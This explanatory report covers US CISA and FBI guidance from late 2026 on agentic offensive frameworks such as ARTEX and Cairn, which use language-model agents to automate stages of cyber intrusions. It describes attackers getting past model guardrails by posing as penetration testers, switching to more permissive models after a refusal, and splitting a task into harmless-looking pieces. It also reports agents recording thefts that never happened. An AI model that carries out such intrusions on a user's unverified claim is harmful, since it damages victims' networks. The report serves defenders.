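# CISA and FBI guidance on malicious agentic offensive frameworks, December 2026

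## What CISA and the FBI published

An agentic offensive framework is software in which AI agents carry out stages of a computer intrusion. An agent is a language model that receives a goal and a set of tools, acts, reads the result and chooses its next step. Between 13 November and 5 December 2026, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published three notices about attackers who use such software. The FBI wrote the first and third. CISA, the civilian US agency that helps American organisations defend their networks, published the second, with a contribution from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

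The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, covered a single tool. ARTEX is open-source software for penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a system to find its weaknesses. According to the FBI, various attackers had used it against organisations around the world since at least August, and some had gained administrator-level control in under three hours from choosing a target. The bureau also warned that ARTEX let people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once.

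CISA published broader guidance two and a half weeks later. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) named ARTEX, Cairn and three other tools. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" at public bodies ranging from federal civilian agencies to local and tribal governments. Others occurred in critical infrastructure, a category that includes power companies, water utilities and hospitals. Its main claim was that these tools make intrusions faster and more numerous without changing the methods of attack.

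On 5 December, the FBI issued a public warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks, and listed government and law enforcement among the targets.

### What each agency does

The FBI describes itself as the lead federal agency for investigating cyber attacks and intrusions. CISA tracks risks, attacks and vulnerabilities and shares what it learns with businesses, government bodies and other organisations, according to its *Cyber Threats and Advisories*.

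A 2016 presidential directive gave the two kinds of work their official names, threat response and asset response. Jeh Johnson, then Secretary of Homeland Security, explained the terms in a statement that MeriTalk reported. Threat response means investigating the crime and finding the culprit. Asset response means helping the victim find the intruder on its systems, repair the damage and keep the incident from spreading to others. The FBI leads threat response. Asset response went to Johnson's department, where CISA took it over after Congress created the agency in 2018.

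The FBI investigates intrusions but does not repair the affected systems. Its poster *Cyber Threat Response* notes that private firms offer repair services, and advises organisations to decide before any intrusion whom they will contact.

The three notices follow this division only loosely. Much of the FBI's material is evidence from its own investigations and from victims' reports that organisations can use to recognise an attack. CISA's alert mostly lists steps to reduce exposure, improve detection and prepare a response. But the FBI's December announcement also has a long list of precautions, which overlaps with CISA's.

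### Alert, flash and public service announcement

CISA issued an alert, the shorter of two formats it uses for such warnings. *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* defines an alert as succinct information about a recent, ongoing or high-impact threat, for readers who need to know at once and react fast. The longer format, the cybersecurity advisory, adds the attackers' methods and indicators of compromise, which are traces that suggest an intrusion, such as network addresses or file names. The alert listed no network addresses or file names of its own and referred readers to the FBI's November notice, warnings from the Canadian and British cyber agencies, and research by Google and Microsoft.

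That November notice is a flash, a technical bulletin for people who run and protect computer systems. The FBI usually offers the information in a flash with "no guarantees or warranties", for use at the recipients' "sole discretion", as it did in *Indictment of China-Based Cyber Actors Associated with APT 41 for Intrusion Activities* (2020), an earlier flash about a Chinese hacking group. The ARTEX flash is marked TLP:CLEAR, which means that anybody may pass it on. The marking comes from a colour scheme that security teams use to show how widely a document may be shared.

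The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime, issues public service announcements. ExecutiveGov describes these as the centre's way of telling consumers about such crime. The December announcement fits that description poorly because it contains about a hundred internet addresses, notes on how attackers probe login systems, and advice on cloud administration. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, wrote that it is mainly for businesses and government agencies. For individual readers, Skinner turned to general precautions from Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, such as updating software and devices, using unique passwords, and turning on two-factor authentication.

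None of the three documents is binding. CISA "urges" organisations to act and supplies its information "as is", and the FBI uses the words "encourages" and "recommends". Federal civilian agencies must obey CISA's binding operational directives, and the alert links to one on deciding which security updates to install first. Those agencies would have to follow that directive even without the alert. State governments and private companies can use it as a guide but are not required to follow it.

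A warning can have consequences for organisations even if it has no legal force. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), John Strand, owner of the firm Black Hills Information Security, said some organisations find such notices uncomfortable because, after a warning, "they may have to answer for what they did in response". Strand still approved of the notices and compared the government's role to that of a weather station.

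### From one tool to a class of tools

Press accounts give two dates for the CISA alert. The web page is dated 30 November, which is the date Zurier used. CISA sent the bulletin to subscribers on the morning of Tuesday 1 December, which *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) gives as the release date. The FBI's Countershift campaign, which urges organisations to prepare for intrusions and report them quickly, also began on 30 November, and Kash Patel, the bureau's director, promoted it the next day. The FBI advisory that Zurier's article of 2 December pairs with CISA's alert is Countershift, not the announcement of 5 December, which did not yet exist.

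The FBI presents that announcement as an update on methods and indicators, and asks readers to use it together with the flash. The November flash covered who released ARTEX, how it works and what attackers had done with it. The December announcement is wider in scope. It covers "ARTEX and other SI frameworks" (SI is the government's current term for AI) and separates warning signs that may appear in any attack by AI agents, such as rapid changes to a request that has just failed, from those specific to ARTEX. The wider scope makes sense because, as the flash reported, copies and variants of ARTEX kept circulating after its developer withdrew the original code in October. A defence that looked only for one named program would probably not last long.

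The two FBI documents give different start dates. In the flash, the FBI wrote that ARTEX had been misused "since at least August 2026". In the announcement, it wrote that AI-enabled campaigns, a category that includes ARTEX attacks, had been under way "since at least October 2026". The words "at least" allow both statements to be true. The October date may refer only to the campaigns behind the newly listed addresses, but the FBI does not explain the difference. Skinner's article attributes the August sentence to the announcement, but it comes from the flash.

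Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued notices in the days before CISA's, according to Otto, and *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) described CISA as joining national agencies that were already giving similar advice. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, welcomed both the alert and Countershift but told Zurier, "I think we're late". The FBI dated the first known misuse of ARTEX to August, about three months before the flash. That date does not show when the bureau learned of the misuse, so it is unclear how slow the warning was.

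### CISA's definition and its central claim

CISA defines agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs) as frameworks that run on a large language model and "use super intelligence (SI) agents to automate stages of offensive cyber activities". A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. It can't act on a network by itself. It needs tools, such as a scanner, and software supplied by the framework that passes it the results so that it can choose what to try next.

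The definition refers to "stages", so a tool meets it if it automates part of an intrusion, even if a person picks the target and takes over later. Intent is not part of the definition, although CISA warns in its title against "malicious use". ARTEX's developer stated that the tool was for authorised security testing, and it is legitimate software when testers use it.

CISA's central claim is that AOFs increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the methods they use. It says attackers also still target the same vulnerabilities, the flaws and mistakes that let an intruder in. With AOFs, however, they reach more organisations and pursue a greater variety of attack paths. An attack path is a chain of weaknesses that leads from an exposed system to a valuable one. A human intruder with limited hours will first try the chains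 most likely to work and may never get to the rest, whereas software that is cheap to run can try many more.

Much of the practical advice depends on the claim that the methods are old. If they are, familiar defences should still work, provided that organisations have them in place and can operate them quickly enough. CISA therefore recommends well-known measures in layers, so that the failure of one does not expose everything behind it. The advice would be incomplete if agents found flaws or routes that human attackers would have missed.

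The alert contains no data for judging the claim. CISA states it in a couple of sentences, presumably based on the incidents it has handled, and has not said how many there were. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had hit.

The FBI put more weight on skill in its flash. It wrote that an attacker with "minimal technical expertise" can now run operations that used to demand experience. This is compatible with CISA's position, because an attacker's inexperience doesn't make an old method new. But it means an organisation may face attackers who could not have threatened it before.

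### Why the notices say "super intelligence"

The FBI's headline of 5 December used the term "Super Intelligence", but not in the technology industry's sense. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that in the industry the term, usually written as one word, refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities.

The wording follows from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* gives a lawyer's summary of its terms. As far as the law permits, executive departments and agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents. They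 do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president's assistant for science and technology had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term and possible changes to statutes that mention AI.

For now, the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. As quoted by Giella, it covers a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that recommends films would qualify. So "SI" in a CISA or FBI notice means AI and does not indicate how capable a system is. The FBI's flash lists Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, all available to the public, among the models that work with ARTEX. The bureau's announcement also warns about "internal SI tools" that read emails and invoices, meaning the AI assistants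 that many offices already use.

Usage varies even inside the government. Giella found both terms on State Department and Department of Energy web pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and the Canadian notice that CISA links to has "ai-enabled tools" in its title. Readers who compare warnings from different governments will see two names for the same technology.

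### The stages of an intrusion

In both of its notices, the FBI described attackers as automating an intrusion "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration", meaning from the first look at a target to the theft of its data. In the flash, it sorted what it had seen of ARTEX into phases using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

*Reconnaissance* is the stage in which the attacker finds out which of an organisation's systems can be reached from the internet, what software they run and where they look weak. An attacker who already has stolen credentials (passwords, keys or anything else that proves identity to a computer) can also test what they give access to.

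*Initial access* is the attacker's first entry into the victim's systems. Attackers may get in through a flaw in a public website, a weak or stolen password, or the account of a supplier whose systems the victim trusts. They then commonly secure a foothold, a way to return if the victim blocks the first route. In some of the cases the flash is based on, they did this by adding their own credentials to applications the victim already used.

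An ordinary account rarely gives access to anything of great value, so the intruder seeks *privileged access*, meaning control of an account or system with administrator-level rights. Specialists call this step privilege escalation. The FBI's figure of under three hours covers the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, not any later theft.

With or without such rights, an intruder can explore the network and try to move between machines, which is called *lateral movement*. The FBI recorded a case in which ARTEX agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's internal directory, the register of its users and computers. It also recorded attempts to move to the servers that control such a directory, but security software on the machines blocked those attempts. The last stage is *exfiltration*, in which the intruder copies data out of the network.

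Real intrusions do not always follow this order. An attacker may find a password on one machine that opens another, then start searching again from there. Many intrusions also take place partly or wholly in cloud services, where each customer organisation has its own separate space, called a tenant. Software in a tenant needs credentials, as people do, and specialists call an account, key or token that a program uses a non-human identity. The FBI warned in its announcement that attackers are taking over these identities instead of planting malicious software, because their activity then blends into normal business.

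A defender who notices any of this in time can attempt *containment*, cutting off the compromised accounts or systems to stop the intrusion from spreading. But a person usually has to see the warning, judge it and decide what to disconnect, and an agent can keep working through the network in the meantime.

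## How an agentic offensive framework works

For some years, attackers who wanted help from a language model asked a chatbot for code or an explanation and then did the work themselves. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers reported that the more advanced attackers had begun to move to agentic workflows, in which the model also carries out the steps. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published a month before CISA's alert, repeated that finding and already used the name "agentic offensive frameworks". The frameworks differ in detail but share a basic design.

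### From a goal to a result

A person writes a goal in ordinary language. In an authorised test, the goal might be to find out whether an outsider could reach a company's customer records. The framework sends the goal to a language model, along with planning instructions and a description of the available tools. The model divides the goal into smaller tasks, such as listing the company's public websites, identifying the software behind each one and checking the login pages for weak settings. Developers usually call the agent that does this a planner or an orchestrator.

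The framework then gives each task to another agent, which may be the same model with different instructions and tools. Several agents can work at once. They rely heavily on security programs, many of them free, that human testers have used for years. To use one, the model writes the program's name and settings, and the framework runs the program and returns the output. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, describes this as a loop in which the result of each action informs the next decision.

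The results also go into a shared record. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a long operation produces far more, so the agents need a memory outside the model. The record holds the systems and weaknesses they have found and their progress. If one agent finds a password, another can look it up there and test what it opens.

From time to time the coordinating agent reads the record and revises the plan. Error messages from failed steps often contain hints about what went wrong, so the model can change the request and try again, or choose another route. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike in which agents switched paths when blocked. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, so this is roughly a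 billion words, though much of it was probably the same record sent to the model repeatedly.

TrustedSec divides such a system into a model, a framework and a deployment. The model reasons and proposes actions. The framework supplies the tools, runs them, keeps the record and sets permissions. The deployment, which is where and how someone runs the software, provides access to a target. Changing any of these can change the outcome, so a framework's name is a poor guide to how capable a given attack will be.

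### Scanners and human teams

Defenders and attackers have long automated part of this work with vulnerability scanners. A scanner runs prepared checks against each system and lists possible matches with known weaknesses. Somebody then has to work out whether each result is real and whether it can be exploited. According to TrustedSec, agents automate this follow-up, but very little of what they send over the network is new. An agent can examine an unusual response that a scanner might only log, write a short script to test an idea about it, and use the result to decide what to do next.

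Human teams do the same follow-up, often with better judgement, but their limited hours also affect which targets they choose. TrustedSec argues that attackers have preferred flaws in widely used products, where one method works against thousands of targets, and have tended to ignore custom applications used by a single organisation. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, whose argument Zorz reports, similarly says that skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else received only uniform automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to use for examining an ordinary organisation's old and forgotten systems closely.

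It is less clear what people can do that agents can't. Resecurity, another security firm, considers human expertise essential for creative exploitation, strategic decisions and the analysis of business logic. Software has a business logic flaw when it works as its programmers intended but the rules are wrong, as when an online shop lets a customer claim the same refund twice. TrustedSec makes the narrower claim that business logic, user roles and login rules need deliberate testing, however long an automated tool has been running. Both firms sell security services, so they have some interest in the answer. Resecurity's claim about creativity looks weaker than TrustedSec's claim, because *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reported that agents have already found at least one previously unknown flaw with little human direction.

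### ARTEX

A developer known as Autumn-27 wrote ARTEX in the programming language Go and released it in July 2026. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, briefly describes its structure. The operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records systems, findings and progress in a shared graph, which stores items and the connections between them. A graph is suitable because an attack path is a chain of connections, such as a website that exposes a password and an account that the password opens.

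CrowdStrike's description, summarised in German in KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026), adds a level in which a main agent coordinates both the planning agents and the workers. Talos may have simplified its description, or the two companies may have looked at different versions.

Talos found that ARTEX does not include a traditional command-and-control program, the separate software attackers commonly use to communicate with machines they have taken over. Operators can add the tools they want because ARTEX supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Talos saw ARTEX on servers alongside several different command-and-control programs, so ARTEX setups can vary a good deal from one server to the next.

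ARTEX also has no language model of its own. According to the FBI, it can use outside models including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) attributes much of the tool's appeal to this design, which lets an operator choose among leading American models, open-source models and models from other countries.

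According to the FBI, Chinese models were the most common in the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, and the DeepSeek Flash family, a line of cheaper models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' adequate capability, relatively low price, and lack of observable guardrails (restrictions that make a model refuse certain requests) when the user presents the work as penetration testing. Price matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents process so much text. For the 1.4 billion tokens of planning in CrowdStrike's case, a difference of one dollar per million tokens would come to $1,400.

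The FBI cites outside research on this point. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published by the Israeli security company Check Point eight days before the flash, reports similar findings. According to Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), Check Point found ten ARTEX servers whose operators had accidentally left their entire databases open to the internet. Models from the DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often, and three of the ten servers had American models configured. Check Point saw guardrails take effect only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

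Ten servers is a small sample, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reported that a Chinese espionage group had run ARTEX with DeepSeek and one other commercial model.

### PentAGI, HexStrike, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn

The other four frameworks that CISA named are also open source, so anyone can read, copy and change the code.

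PentAGI is the oldest of them. A developer called VXControl released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2025 for security professionals, according to Cyber Security News' *PentAGI*. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an orchestrator that receives the goal and coordinates three specialists. The researcher gathers information and looks up known vulnerabilities, the developer plans the attack, and the executor runs commands inside containers, which are environments isolated from the rest of the computer. The agents can draw on a long-term store, the context of the current work and a history of earlier episodes. When the exchange with the model grows too long, PentAGI summarises the older parts. The user can watch the chain of steps as a graph in a web browser.

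HexStrike relies more on software that the user already has. Talos notes that it connects to programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and gives the model inside them access to security tools. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it has more than 150 of these tools, along with dozens of specialised agents for jobs such as researching vulnerabilities. HexStrike's website presents it as an aid to authorised red teaming (simulated attacks that an organisation orders against itself), finding flaws that companies pay outsiders to report, and hacking competitions. Its maker, Muhammad Osama, is a security researcher who also publishes training material. According to Berkowitz, the project's documentation states explicitly that users need authorisation. Attackers still tried to use HexStrike to exploit newly disclosed flaws soon after its release.

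A developer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ uploaded the first CyberStrikeAI code on 8 November 2025. The developer calls it an "AI-native security testing platform" and lists more than 100 tools, an orchestration engine, predefined roles for the agents and packages of specialised testing skills. TrendAI, a security business of Trend Micro, later examined a server from which an attacker had used the platform against organisations in Japan. In The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), TrendAI's researchers describe how 44 agents divided the work, from reconnaissance to data theft and automatic reporting. The researchers found a report in the same format and an index of evidence for each of at least 19 organisations, and took this as a sign that the platform had produced them by a set process.

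Team Cymru, which drew attention to CyberStrikeAI's origins in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, believes that the tool's developer, Ed1s0nZ, has "some ties to the Chinese government". Ed1s0nZ submitted the tool to a project of Knownsec, a Chinese firm that reportedly works for the Ministry of State Security and the military. The developer's profile also mentioned an award from a national vulnerability database that the ministry oversees, until Ed1s0nZ removed the reference. This is evidence of contact with these organisations, but it does not establish that the Chinese government ordered the tool or controls it.

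Cairn's developer, oritera, describes it as a general-purpose problem-solving engine that looks for a path from a starting point to a goal when nobody knows the route in advance. Penetration testing was its first test case, but SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, also mentions mathematical proofs as a use.

Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, explains the design for the security company NorForge. Each project has an "origin" and a goal. An agent posts each discovery, called a "fact", to a blackboard that every agent in the project can read. What the agent decides to do next is an "intent". Facts lead to new intents, which produce more facts, until a chain reaches the goal, though many chains lead nowhere. A person can also post hints on the blackboard, and the agents use them along with their own discoveries.

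The tools differ mainly in how they coordinate work. PentAGI has a few agents with fixed jobs under an orchestrator, and CyberStrikeAI uses the same design with dozens of roles. ARTEX also has a hierarchy, but stores much of the shared knowledge in its graph. Cairn coordinates mostly through its blackboard. HexStrike can leave the planning to the AI program the user connects to it. A victim would have trouble seeing these differences because the frameworks run many of the same scanning programs.

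### What people still do

People still set the agents' goals. Amazon's security researchers found a Cairn server that a group with links to China had used against universities in East Asia. Zorz reported that the operator supplied a list of network addresses and a very short goal, and that the agents then adapted for nearly a full day without being told what to try next. The operator stepped in for one later session to give the agents a route into a second university's network and point them towards other machines there.

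The databases that Check Point examined show a similar arrangement on a larger scale. In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives, nearly 1,400 per objective. The operators gave no further instructions after setting the objectives. In other cases, operators checked progress, asked whether a target had been compromised yet or adjusted the priorities.

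Attackers can also automate part of the targeting. Snorre describes one group with more than 1,100 Cairn projects, whose tasks appear to come from an automated pipeline. A typical task listed online shops that software had already confirmed accepted orders. Someone presumably chose to target online shops and built the pipeline, but no one had to pick each victim.

Many attackers delegate much less to AI. TrendAI studied two other operations against Japanese organisations alongside the CyberStrikeAI case. In one, a person led the attack and used a language model to help plan it and write tools faster. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts. Neither fits CISA's definition of a framework well, because the definition requires agents to carry out stages of the attack themselves. Attackers may also use a framework for only part of an operation. According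 to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), several established hacking groups used ARTEX to speed up work they were already doing, such as reconnaissance and password attacks.

### Where the design fails

Agents make many requests in a short time, and the FBI warns that ARTEX's traffic may set off alerts. An operator can slow the agents down to make them less conspicuous, but this loses some of the advantage of using them. TrustedSec adds that running agents in parallel does not make their traffic disappear.

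The agents also report successes that did not happen. The cryptocurrency campaign produced 230 findings, including some serious weaknesses, but earned the attacker nothing. Check Point found that the agents had sometimes mistaken a successful server reply for a successful theft. Such a reply may mean only that the server processed the request. These mistakes can spread because other agents read the shared record and may rely on a false entry.

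TrustedSec points out that repeated testing improves accuracy when the model uses each response to refine or reject an idea, but repeating the same mistaken assumption achieves nothing. An agent can use many tokens on a false lead. At one of the universities in Amazon's case, the Cairn agents worked on a single server for about 16 hours without getting in, then tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed. They eventually found another way in. A penetration tester who bills by the hour could hardly afford so many failed attempts, but an attacker with a cheap model can.

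The frameworks can have security problems of their own. *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have found flaws in ARTEX itself. Many operators also leave their control panels unprotected, which can reveal victims' passwords and weaknesses to anyone who finds the panels. Snorre also found open panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers and displayed their clients' results. Open panels have been a main source of researchers' knowledge about how attackers use these tools. Amazon, Check Point and NorForge all relied on them, so published research probably overrepresents careless operators. Operators who secure their servers may choose different models, supervise their agents more closely or get better results.

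A framework without its own model also depends on whoever supplies one. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can refuse requests, raise the price or close the account. Secondary features can also depend on a supplier. PentAGI's optional component for storing relationships between tools, targets and weaknesses across sessions needs an OpenAI account, even if another company's model runs the main agents.

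### What model developers can and cannot do

Developers of hosted models have used this position against attackers. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. The company studied the account holders' activity, then updated Claude's classifiers, programs that screen for signs of misuse, to pick out the most dangerous users. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they organise the model's work, rather than in technical skill. This fits the FBI's warning about inexperienced attackers, because a framework supplies ready-made orchestration to anyone who installs it. The study period ended about four months before ARTEX's release, so the number of bans does not show how many ARTEX users Anthropic has stopped.

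Screening is difficult because an authorised tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and usually the only evidence that the system's owner has agreed is the user's word. A developer that refused all such requests would shut out the professionals for whom most of these frameworks were intended, but one that accepts the user's word is easy to fool. A supplier may also see only part of an operation, because an attacker can split the requests between models from two companies, as the group in CrowdStrike's report did.

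One developer's restrictions may achieve little if other developers are more permissive. The operator who encountered Opus 5.5's guardrails only had to select another model to keep using ARTEX. The restriction may still have hindered the attacker if the replacement was less capable, but Check Point's findings do not measure that.

Developers have the least influence over models that attackers run on their own machines. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. PentAGI supports these local models, which organisations can legitimately use on networks they keep disconnected from the internet for security. Requests to a local model never reach its developer, so the developer cannot screen them or close an attacker's account. It also cannot recall downloaded copies. It can train the model to refuse dangerous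 requests before release, but users can often remove that training.

The popularity of DeepSeek's models does not mean that most attackers work this way. DeepSeek also sells access to models on its own servers, and running large models requires expensive hardware, so some of these attackers are probably paying customers. DeepSeek could cut them off if it identified them.

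## How the tools spread and who uses them

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 had used its models in an espionage campaign. *Autonomous Offense IRL* (Waisman, 2025) summarised the findings a day later. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, government and chemical manufacturing. The model did roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from scouting targets to preparing to steal data, while people supervised. The operators had posed as security engineers and given the model the work in small pieces that looked harmless.

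Waisman's company, XBOW, sells AI-driven security testing and stands to gain if customers worry about such attacks, but Waisman still doubted part of the account. Waisman questioned why a serious Chinese group would rely on Anthropic's standard models when it would know that Anthropic watches for misuse and learns from it. Waisman assumed that well-funded states had already built private systems. They may have, but later cases make the group's choice look less strange. CrowdStrike, for instance, found a Chinese espionage group running ARTEX with two commercial models in October 2026.

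Criminals also began to take an interest in openly published frameworks in 2025, and HexStrike is one of the earliest reported cases. According to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Amit Weigman of Check Point said that attackers quickly used the newly released tool against recently discovered flaws in Citrix network equipment. He published screenshots of forum posts in which alleged attackers discussed HexStrike. These posts are good evidence of interest but weaker evidence of successful break-ins, because people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate.

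### The release and withdrawal of ARTEX

The FBI dates ARTEX's release on GitHub to July 2026, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. The FBI also reports that the project collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks. A star is a GitHub user's bookmark, and developers treat the number of stars as a rough measure of interest. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, the release fell around 30 July, which might explain why the sources differ.

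Greig, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, identifies the developer behind the name Autumn-27 as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer had said that ARTEX was for authorised tests on an agreed list of systems. Attackers were using it by August, within weeks of its release. On 8 October, the developer took down the code repository, denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and published a statement saying that malicious actors had abused it. The project would continue as closed source, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), so outsiders could no longer read or copy new versions.

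That decision did not affect the copies people already had. Anyone with an account on a code-sharing site can fork a project, which makes a complete copy that they can change and publish. Forks usually survive when the original is removed. Somebody published an English translation of ARTEX on the day of the removal. By 24 November, the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times the FBI's estimate for the original, and more than 6,900 forks. The Hacker News reports that on 20 November people were forking it about once every two minutes. Many of them probably never ran the program, since making a fork takes one click.

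Some of the copies have new names or new features. The security company ReversingLabs, whose work The Hacker News cites, examined 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks. The FBI also mentions archived copies, versions adapted for particular languages or regions, and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. It is not clear who sells it. The Hacker News lists a program with almost the same name among the renamed forks, which would suggest that someone other than the original developer sells it, but the two sources may be describing different products.

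### What the removal achieved

The Hacker News reports that ARTEX spread faster after its code was withdrawn, although the withdrawal was supposed to slow it down. It cites a count of new ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators run the framework. Fewer than ten appeared on the open internet each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

The removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but there is some reason to doubt that the removal caused the increase, because use was already growing quickly while the original was still available. Of the 8,427 consoles researchers found, 831 first appeared before the removal and 7,596 after it. Very few of the 831 appeared in August, so most must date from September and the first week of October, when new consoles were probably appearing at well over 100 a week.

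Publicity is another possible cause. Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Check Point and the FBI all published warnings about ARTEX in the six weeks after the removal, and newspapers covered its use against banks in South Korea. Each report helped defenders, but more people also learned from it that the tool existed and worked. The English translation made the tool usable by people who couldn't read the Chinese original. The console data cannot show how much each factor contributed, and nobody knows how many consoles there would have been if the developer had left the code in place.

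The removal may have had smaller benefits. If the developer has kept improving ARTEX in private, attackers who use the old code don't automatically get those improvements. They would have to rely on whoever maintains their fork, who might be less skilled or might have tampered with the code. No published evidence shows that this has hindered anyone.

### Two counts of exposed consoles

In its flash of 13 November, the FBI wrote that researchers had identified more than 1,600 publicly exposed consoles, meaning consoles that anyone on the internet can reach, as of early November. Greig traces the figure to Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines and the software they run. However, *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos* (Censys, 2026) gives 1,465 hosts, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 instances on 9 November.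 The FBI may have used a later scan. It may also have counted consoles rather than hosts, since a host is a single machine that can run more than one console.

The figure of 8,427 comes from research published by the security company Intezer and linked by The Hacker News. Intezer used records from Validin, a service that repeatedly crawls the internet and stores what it finds. Every version of ARTEX, including the English translation and the renamed forks, displays the same small icon in the browser, so Intezer searched the records for that icon and counted every internet address where it appeared between 1 June and 24 November.

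The two figures measure different things, so they don't show growth from 1,600 to 8,427 in three weeks. Censys estimated how many consoles existed at about one time. Intezer's figure is a running total that includes consoles that had disappeared long before the count ended. Half of ARTEX consoles stayed reachable for no more than about eight days, so a running total can be much higher than the number that exist at any one time.

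Intezer's data show about 4,200 consoles online in the final week, which is a better figure to compare with the Censys count. The comparison suggests that the number of active consoles rose considerably during November. It is still rough, because a week's total will include some consoles that were never online at the same time, and the two companies detect ARTEX differently.

The published figures probably understate how long consoles last. The researchers found 1,458 that stayed up for 30 days or more, but a large share of the consoles first appeared after 25 October and could not have reached 30 days before the data ended.

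The running total may overstate or understate the number of installations. It counts a console again if the operator moves it to a server with a new address, and it misses consoles that operators hide. The FBI thinks total deployments are probably "significantly higher" once systems behind firewalls and on private networks are included.

Measured the same way, ARTEX was far more common than the other frameworks, although it is the newest. The researchers' totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because both tools were already online before June. The undercount probably doesn't change the order, since ARTEX's lead is so wide, but it makes exact ratios meaningless.

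### Why a console does not prove an attack

Security researchers and red teams run many of the consoles, as The Hacker News acknowledges. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes how Baldur Security, a Danish firm, ran ARTEX against its own internet domain. If Baldur's console had been exposed during the test, a scan would have counted it the same way as a criminal's. Other consoles may belong to students or curious people who installed the program, looked at it and deleted it a few days later, which would fit the short lifespans.

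The other software on a server can help tell the users apart. TechRadar reports that at least a tenth of the instances found in early November ran alongside other malicious tools, which would be about 150 servers. This evidence is imperfect because red teams imitate attackers and often use the same programs. The remaining instances could also belong to attackers, who can keep different tools on different machines.

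Among consoles with a readable title, 80 per cent were in Chinese, 19 per cent in English and about 1 per cent in Korean. These figures show which version was installed, which is weak evidence of who was using it. The original version was in Chinese, and an attacker in any country could have installed it, using a browser's translation feature if necessary.

The counts are most useful as a measure of how available and popular ARTEX has become. They cannot be converted into a number of attackers or attacks, because an exposed console may have been used against hundreds of targets or never used against anyone else's system.

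### State-linked groups and organised criminals

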